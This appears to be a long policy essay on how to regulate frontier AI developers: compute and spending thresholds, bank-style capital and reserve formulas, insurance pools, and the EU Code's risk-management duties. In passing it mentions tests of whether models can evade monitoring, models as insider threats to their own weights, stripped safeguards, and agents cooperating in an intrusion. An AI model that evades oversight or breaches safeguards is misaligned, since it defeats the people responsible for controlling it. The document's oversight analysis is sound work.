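Part of their case is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better the longer it runs. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. o1-mini's training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch that GPT-5 used less computation in its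 first stage of training than its predecessor. Kaplan's disclosure considerably strengthens this part of the argument.

Training compute is also hard to define. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and it is unclear whether the compute used to produce that text should count. Training runs also crash and restart from a saved copy, which raises the question of whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation that customers use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer answers that kept them just under the threshold, much as banks manage their year-end figures.

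Some dangers also don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, and another that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They also point to large groups of small models working together, none of which would reach a compute threshold alone. Agents worked together in the Hugging Face intrusion, which makes that last example less speculative than it was in 2025.

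Their model is financial regulation, where requirements often depend on an institution's size because financial products change quickly. Drug regulators approve one product at a time, which works when development takes years and a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system can become riskier overnight if someone finds a way round its safeguards, so in this respect frontier developers look more like banks than drug companies.

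The main objection is that spending is only a loose measure of danger. The efficiency gains that undermine the compute test will eventually undermine a spending test too, as a company with $200 million becomes able to build what used to cost $2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the spending threshold would need revising, though less often than a compute threshold, because the set of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That seems right for companies at the frontier, but a spending test offers no protection against a cheap model two years behind the frontier that can still help somebody make a pathogen.

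Spending is also hard to define. The FRONTIER Act counts money that a company pays for developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, whatever the accounting treatment. A draft statute by Ball counts spending that is recognised under standard US accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. A developer that uses the same chips to train models and serve customers would have to split the cost between the two, and would have some freedom in how it did so. Auditors already do this kind of work, though.

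### Testing for capability directly

Legislators care about what a model can do, so they could try to measure its capabilities directly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would start with thresholds of 10^26 operations plus $100 million a year in training costs, then have the regulator switch to a capability-based definition once a workable one exists.

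A reliable measure is difficult to find. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their work by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Zvi objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this score ignores everything a model learns afterwards and that different training data make companies' scores hard to compare. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of the finished model's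 abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successor.

These are better measures of danger, but they are awkward to use for deciding which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law. Results also depend heavily on how a tester runs the model, as the widely varying rates in the 2026 intrusion tests showed. And a regulator would need the company's cooperation to run the tests before it had any authority to require that cooperation.

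It is sounder to choose which companies to supervise based on their spending, and to set how strict the requirements are for each model based on its capabilities. A company then cannot avoid supervision by declining to test its models. A training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations could remain to catch developers that spend little, provided the regulator can raise or lower it.

### Who escapes

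| Developer | EU | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company with one model above 10^26 and another at 5 × 10^25 | Both models covered | Company covered; smaller model not | Company covered; smaller model not |
| Rich company with every model between 10^25 and 10^26 | Models covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Model covered | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
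| Company with no sales, $12 billion of AI spending and a model above 10^26 that it uses only in-house | Probably not covered | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
| Company whose only model is dangerous but took 5 × 10^24 | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

Letting start-ups off lightly is deliberate. New York also exempts its universities' academic research.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from any of these laws, and in the American texts it counts as deploying the model. People who download and modify the weights may not be covered. California's definition applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computation, so a company that adds a little training to somebody else's model seems to have no obligations under it. The European Commission's guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as a new provider only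 if they add roughly a third of the original computation, although removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

Unreleased models are harder to dismiss as marginal. Kaplan's charts included three that Anthropic had not released, dating from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers. The EU's Act applies mainly to models placed on the market. New York's law goes further, requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

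But whether a developer counts as "large" depends on its revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would stay in New York's lower tier and would not have to send those summaries. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it in the lowest tier, even if it had spent $12 billion, because it would fail the $50 million revenue test. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending one. This would affect few start-ups, since few spend $1 billion in three years.

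## Requiring money to be held against model risk

A law could require the developers it covers to hold money against the harm their models might do. In setting the amount, the bank capital rule for operational risk is a much better guide than the rule for loans, because the danger from a frontier model has nothing to do with borrowers failing to repay. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. This includes fraud, hacking, computer failures and legal settlements, but excludes damage to the bank's reputation.

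### The bank formula for operational risk

The calculation starts with the bank's size. The bank works out its "business indicator", which is roughly a three-year average of its income from interest, fees and trading. It then applies rates that rise in steps, as income tax does: 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the next €29 billion and 18% on the rest. The Committee's own example has a business indicator of €35 billion:

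(1 × 12%) + (29 × 15%) + (5 × 18%) = €5.37 billion

This result is the business indicator component, or BIC. The bank then adjusts it for its own record of losses:

capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

ILM stands for internal loss multiplier. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. (The number e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.) When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is exactly 1. For the bank in the example, different loss records give these results:

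| Average annual losses over ten years | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 0.73 | €3.9 billion |
| €358 million | €5.37 billion | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
| €1 billion | €15 billion | 1.38 | €7.4 billion |

If the bank in the third row pays an extra €5 billion to settle a lawsuit, its ten-year average annual loss rises by €500 million. Its required capital rises to about €7.1 billion until the payment is no longer included in the average.

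A bank without at least five years of good loss data normally uses the BIC alone. The Committee also lets each country ignore loss records for all its banks, even those with decades of them. Australia does so and Canada does not, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The American proposal of March 2026 would also base the requirement on the BIC alone, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

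An AI developer could fill in the first half of the formula from its accounts, but it would have almost no loss data for the second half. Anthropic was five years old in 2026, and no developer has a catastrophic loss on its books. With the BIC alone, a developer with a business indicator of €35 billion would need €5.37 billion of capital whether its models were harmless or could help someone make a virus.

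Ten years of data would not help much. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a decade without one is 99%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of such a decade is still 90%. In both cases, the formula would cut the requirement by nearly half after a decade with a clean record. The formula also counts only the company's own losses. The Hugging Face intrusion would add to OpenAI's record only what OpenAI paid for repairs, fines or settlements, however much others lost.

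### Estimating a catastrophe without a loss record

Insurers usually model large losses by estimating how often an event happens and how much it costs each time. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Speculation* that past events cannot supply either number for frontier AI, because nobody has yet thought of some of the possible disasters. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The two teams would repeat the exercise to produce estimates for more of the possible disasters over time.

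The precedent is the American government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it told insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and gave them the street corner, day, time and wind speed. An insurer can do this because it knows which buildings and workers it covers nearby. But the exercise covered only the size of the loss, whereas underwriters of AI risk would also have to estimate its probability, which is harder.

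The most detailed attempt to do both concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiplied four quantities to get an expected annual loss:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raised each of these four figures by half, the expected loss would be about $506 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who estimated each figure at twice its true value would overstate the loss sixteenfold.

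Their results suggest this problem is real. AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and AI models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the rest. The models also estimated the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimated increases were sometimes more than ten times theirs. The two decreases may partly reflect how the AI models handled uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

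Only broad forecasts exist for biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

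Expressing that in money requires another assumption. If a regulator valued each death at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and the extra 1.2 percentage points would add $12 billion of expected harm a year. An insurer would have to charge at least that much in annual premiums, plus its own costs. It would also need access to the full $1 trillion if the epidemic happened. Somebody would then have to divide the $12 billion among the developers.

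Forecasts that cover more kinds of harm are harder to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. The event could involve any kind of AI, including military systems and transport, so only part of this probability relates to frontier developers.

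The median expert estimated a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. The assumed speed of progress alone changes the estimate about twelvefold.

AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found an average estimate of 10.2% across models, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models are trained on much of the same writing. Estimates rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive.

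A regulator could use any of these estimates to set an amount, but the choice would rest more on judgement than on calculation. The AI proposals deal with this in different ways. The merits of each depend on whether it pays victims, whether it changes what developers do before any harm occurs, and how easily a developer can manipulate the amount.

### A reserve based on token revenue

In July 2026 a former investment-bank trader proposed that AI developers hold a reserve in proportion to their income from tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. The percentage depends on how well anyone can verify the model's behaviour. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. If all of that counted as token revenue, the reserve would be:

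| Type of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $0.2–0.5 billion |
| General-purpose, tested and audited | 5–10% | $0.9–1.7 billion |
| Highly capable, autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $3.4–6 billion |

The top-tier reserve would cover $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It would pay for at most 5% of a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina ($125 billion) and 0.6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the company added $6 billion every quarter and never drew on the reserve, it would take more than five years to reach the cost of Katrina. Victims might not receive even these amounts unless they had a legal right to the reserve ahead of the company's other creditors.

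The proposal's main purpose is to change companies' conduct. A company that moved from the 35% rate to the 10% rate would free about $4.3 billion of the reserve on that quarter's revenue. If tying up money costs the company 6% a year more than the money earns, it would save around $255 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of testing. The proposer also expects investors to put a lower value on companies with large reserves, which would give managers a further reason to make their models easier to verify.

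A developer could easily inflate its share of verified outputs, however, by having the model answer many simple arithmetic questions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that an output meets a stated rule, and a dangerous output, such as a correct recipe for a pathogen, can also meet such a rule. The proposer accepts that proof alone does not make a model safe and would add adversarial tests and other checks. But the regulator would then again have to judge the quality of a developer's testing.

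Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $20 million in token revenue and a model as dangerous as Anthropic's would hold at most $7 million at the 35% rate. A laboratory that used its models only in-house or published its weights for free would hold nothing. The bank formula's use of income to measure operational risk is at least based on decades of experience.

The proposer calls this reserve "capital", but it is money set aside to keep cash available for victims. Unless the company raises new equity to fill the reserve, its owners have no more to lose than before. Shareholders would lose more in a disaster if the company held capital in the banking sense, but little cash might be left for victims.

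### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta avoids the problem of setting a sum of money by not requiring one. The "buffers" are safeguards and testing time, and their size depends on three measurements. The first is the product of computing power, autonomy and reach described earlier, which Mehta calls Effective Compute-at-Risk. The second, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has full access to the model:

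weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta's worked example is an imaginary model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is used by about 400 researchers inside a large developer. Its autonomy is 0.70 (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the operations by the central values for autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the regulator uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The autonomy range is wide because the company disclosed only part of what the model can do, and fuller disclosure might have kept the model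 out of that tier.

The testing record looks like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the top tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so this one is 412 hours short. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The company must therefore cut the model off from most of the network, suspend its access to the product system, stop adding users or tools, and pay for independent tests. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

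These restrictions would change conduct directly but would not compensate victims. The weights also give the developer a reason to allow outside testers full access, because a national institute with that access would need 412 more hours to fill the gap, while the developer's own team would need about 1,370. The developer could still fill it with its own staff, perhaps by repeating old tests, so Mehta wants to discount hours that duplicate earlier testing.

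A less obvious weakness is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used models. If a competitor doubles the reach of the most widely used model, the imaginary model's upper value for reach falls from 0.25 to 0.125, its score falls to 3.2 × 10^25, and it leaves the top tier although nothing about it has changed. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. Fixing the scale to a particular year's models and revising it openly would be safer.

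The same problem affects Mehta's version of the counter-cyclical buffer. Under Basel III, national authorities can require extra capital when lending is growing unusually fast relative to the economy, and release it in a downturn. Mehta would tighten safeguards when a "Capability Surge Index" rises. The index mainly tracks how fast the combined Compute-at-Risk scores of the leading developers are growing. The authority would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in a quarter, though, the relative scores would not change, and this part of the index would not register the surge. Two other inputs, test results that cross danger thresholds and progress on standard benchmarks for agents, would have to detect it.

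Mehta would also relax the safeguards when progress slows, partly because rules that visibly loosen may survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. Fast progress seems a reasonable trigger for adding safeguards, but a slowdown seems a poor reason to remove them. Bank regulators release the buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Loosening the controls on a dangerous model has no comparable benefit in an emergency, and a pause in progress does not make existing models safer.

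Mehta discusses gaming at length and proposes standard tables for assigning the factors, outside audits, and publication of the company's own score beside the standard one. Mehta concedes that even with these measures, auditors would have no balance sheet to check an AI model's capabilities against.

### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance would leave pricing to insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares it with car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Because insurers pay for crashes, they fund an institute that rates cars for safety, and they want its ratings to be accurate. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build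 in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

For frontier developers, though, insurance on this scale does not exist. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of one AI insurer said that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. Anthropic concedes in its share-sale filing that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

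AI losses are hard to insure because they can be simultaneous as well as large. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But they cannot price a fault in one widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once, because insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen separately.

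A small policy also gives an insurer little incentive to scrutinise the developer. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no reason to spend $20 million a year inspecting a developer's security. A mandate would therefore have to require a large amount of cover to affect catastrophic risk. It would also have to stop developers from buying the policy from their own subsidiaries, because such a policy puts no outsider's money at stake.

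American nuclear law shows one way to provide more cover than insurers will sell. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess. eCFR gives the current limits as $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, of which the industry's scheme can collect no more than $24.714 million in a year. With 95 reactors, the total comes to:

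$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise this to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay.

Companies do not have to set aside their share of the second layer in advance, but each must show every year that it could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If a company fails to pay after an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. Collecting a full share takes more than six years at the annual limit on payments, so victims of a very large accident might have to wait for compensation.

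The pool has never had to pay. The costliest American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, well within the first layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. US law would cap liability for a similar accident at three American reactors at $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, and it creates by statute the same gap as the judgment-proof problem, between the harm a company can cause and the amount it can be made to pay. Supporters reply that victims have a dependable source of money at little cost to the taxpayer.

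The second layer also costs a careful reactor owner exactly as much as a careless one. An owner cannot reduce its share by running its own plant well, except by preventing the accident altogether. It does have a strong reason to care how everyone else runs theirs. That mutual interest is what AI proposals most want to copy. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, writing with Trout and Kvist, proposes an insurer owned by the frontier developers themselves. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. A court case usually ends in a settlement between lawyers, they argue, without an expert finding out what went wrong. (Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.)

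*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours such a mutual insurer and cites Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the owners of American nuclear plants created. That company covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant, while Price-Anderson covers harm to the public. An AI mutual would help victims only if it covered harm to the public.

Each member would owe more than in the nuclear industry because there are so few members. Split equally among five frontier developers, a pool of $15 billion would cost each of them $3 billion. Covering a disaster as costly as Katrina would cost each $25 billion, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost each $200 billion. The members would have to pay just when a disaster had frightened their customers and investors away from AI. A weakness that several developers shared could also make them all liable at once.

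Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes federal reinsurance for this reason. Each developer would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb frequent smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest ones. This is the most likely of these schemes to pay victims in full, but it would give developers the least reason to avoid the largest disasters unless the government charged for its cover according to risk. Charging that way would bring back the problem of estimating the risk.

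Investors could supply some of the money instead. With a catastrophe bond, investors lend money that stays in a separate account. If a defined disaster happens, the account pays out and the investors lose their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence. The money would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But bondholders cannot inspect a company's security as an insurer can, and lawyers would dispute whether a model had caused the defined disaster.

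Insurance is probably harder to game than a formula, because an insurer can change its questions when it suspects a customer of hiding something. A developer can still conceal what it knows, and the members of a mutual insurer share an interest in low premiums as well as in safety. A government could reduce the temptation to keep premiums too low by setting the minimum amount of cover itself.

### When money cannot undo the harm

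*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that AI agents can have no equivalent of bank capital. Bank losses are all in money, so a bank can add them up and hold one sum against the total. An agent might leak passwords, send a payment to the wrong account and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no obvious way to convert these harms into a common unit. Any conversion rate a regulator chose would hide a value judgment inside a formula, as the $10 million per death used above does.

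Capital can also absorb a loss from any source, whereas each safeguard protects only against particular risks. For example, extra staff to review an agent's actions cannot replace the ability to undo them. A reserve also cannot restore a destroyed system that had no backup, or make up for deaths. The paper concludes that the only answer to irreversible harm is to make the action that causes it impossible in advance.

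This objection is right about deaths, but much of the harm from AI so far has been financial. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that Google's AI search summaries invented a lawsuit against the company. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer after a video call with AI-generated copies of their colleagues. Courts and insurers can put a price on losses like these. The proposal for the token-revenue scheme makes a similar argument. It accepts that the non-financial risks matter more but argues that the financial ones are what policymakers can control.

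Requiring developers to hold money or insurance can also change their conduct when their owners have little to lose. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of equity and a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm, so its owners bear only a tenth of the expected cost. If the law made the developer buy $20 billion of insurance at a fair price, it would pay the full expected cost of $200 million a year in premiums, and less if it made the accident less likely. The requirement would change conduct less at a company whose owners have $100 billion at stake, since they would already bear a $20 billion loss.

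A reserve gives owners too little incentive to prevent the largest harms. In the earlier example, a safety measure cost $300 million a year and halved a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The owners would need $600 billion at stake for the measure to save them as much as it cost. That is a hundred times the largest reserve in the token-revenue table, so a regulator would have to require the safety measure itself for harm on this scale.

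## Writing risk-management duties that an outsider can check

If the law requires safety measures directly, an outsider has to be able to tell whether the company took them. The most detailed attempt to write such duties is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can choose to follow it to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it goes far beyond what the industry was already doing.

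### The cycle of duties in the EU Code

A developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework and then takes each covered model through the same steps before release and after any important change. It sends the results in a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

| Step | What the developer must do | What would show that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Consider four named risks, look for others, and write scenarios for each | The scenarios, and an account of how staff searched |
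| Set thresholds | Define measurable tiers of risk, including one the model has not reached | A dated framework that gives reasons for the tiers |
| Test the model | Run state-of-the-art tests and bring in outside evaluators | Full results, sample transcripts and the evaluators' reports |
| Apply safeguards | Protect the model against misuse and theft | Results of attempts to break the safeguards |
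| Decide on release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | A written justification, and a record of how the company decided |
| Monitor | Watch the released model and let outsiders study it | Updated reports and outsiders' published findings |
| Report | Tell the AI Office about serious incidents | Dated reports that match the company's logs |

The four named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For a model that is good at biology, one scenario might be that a person with little laboratory training uses it to make a known virus. An inspector can easily confirm that the scenarios exist, but needs expertise to notice one that the developer left out.

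Thresholds do little to constrain a developer that picks them after seeing the test results. The developer must therefore approve its framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The developer must also log what changed in each revision and why, so there is a record if it raises a threshold just before a launch. The framework must also include a forecast of when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

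The developer's staff who test the model must have skills and tools that match those of the people who might misuse it, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

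The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can reveal a mundane fault in a test, such as a software bug that made the model look weak. But if 1% of the transcripts contain something alarming, five random samples will miss it 95% of the time. An inspector would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

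The security duties are easier to check because the chapter describes an attacker that an outside security team can imitate. The developer must at least be able to keep out a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. The developer must also guard against insiders, including the model itself, and keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights. A model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt.

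The release decision is the hardest step to check. The developer has to find each risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. But it also decides what "acceptable" means, and it may estimate a risk in a single word, such as "moderate". Two developers with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply, and an outsider could verify only that each had followed its own criteria.

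After release, the developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. For its most capable models, it must update the Model Report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fall under the five-day rule if the Code covered the model involved, even though nobody was hurt. But the five days start only when the developer learns of its model's role, and Anthropic took at least six months to discover one incident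 involving its own model.

Much of the paperwork can follow a template, such as the framework that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published for companies to adapt. A company can fill in the template and produce a document that looks right without doing what it has promised. An outsider can check the company's behaviour only through transcripts, logs and other people's tests.

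### Company frameworks beside international standards

Other industries have been writing risk-management duties for decades. The Oxford-led paper *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

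Both kinds of document set out the same broad expectations: a company should make particular people responsible for managing risk, analyse its risks, compare them with some criterion, reduce those that are too high, and revise these arrangements from time to time.

The company frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers and say little about how staff would discover a new one. They rarely explain how thresholds were chosen, and most don't commit the company to providing enough staff and money. The most serious gap is between test results and risk, because a company may announce that a model has reached its "high" tier for biology without estimating how much likelier an attack has become or how many people it might kill. It is also unclear whether "high" for biology is as dangerous as "high" for hacking. Aviation has a numerical standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion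 flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The international standards have different gaps. Their drafters envisaged AI systems with a known purpose, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The general standards do not explicitly cover incident reporting and rarely mention testing by outsiders. The companies developed several useful practices themselves, such as quick early tests that trigger fuller ones, and staged releases.

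Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish. The EU Code partly meets this recommendation by requiring reasons for thresholds, adequate resources, and an estimate of each risk's probability and severity. But "moderate" counts as an estimate, so the gap between test results and risk remains. The estimate an outsider would most want to check is still the developer's own judgement.

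### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banks had much better data than AI developers do, and their estimates still went wrong once capital requirements depended on them. Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default on a loan within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital.

German banks began using this approach in 2007, moving one group of loans at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, then, an adopting bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this split to test the estimates, with data from the German central bank's loan register on 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach.

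Their central comparison is between two of those 45 banks that lend to the same company. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the next year, but a low estimate reduces the capital that only one of them must hold. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not, yet actual losses on the loans they covered were similar or higher. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

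The bias was greatest for the loans that looked safest, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital:

| Loans, by the bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate ÷ bank's estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
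| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

Supervisors had examined these models, and banks had to show that they had already used each one for three years. A supervisor might have noticed if risk estimates for existing borrowers had suddenly fallen when a group of loans moved to the new system, but the bias was mainly in new loans. Supervisors were also checking hundreds of models one at a time, and they did not see the loans' interest rates. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They accept that a bank may have won extra business from borrowers whose risk its model happened to underestimate, but the bank would be short of capital whether or not the bias was deliberate.

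*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a related bias in the United States. Banks often share a large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. Plosser and Santos compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for each loan, using 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's 69% above.

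Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Their estimates of default probability were up to one percentage point lower than those of strongly capitalised banks, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. The bias was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. This study compares the banks with each other and not with later defaults, so it cannot show which bank was right. The German study does compare banks' estimates with later defaults.

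The Basel Committee's main repair, in its 2017 package, was an "output floor". The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with standard weights that the Committee sets, and then uses

the larger of (own-model figure) and (72.5% × standardised figure)

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and €55 billion under its own models. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion. Using its own models can still lower its requirement by up to 27.5% from the standard level, so it keeps some incentive to measure risk well. The floor applies to the bank's total, so an optimistic estimate for one group of loans can still go unnoticed if the others are cautious.

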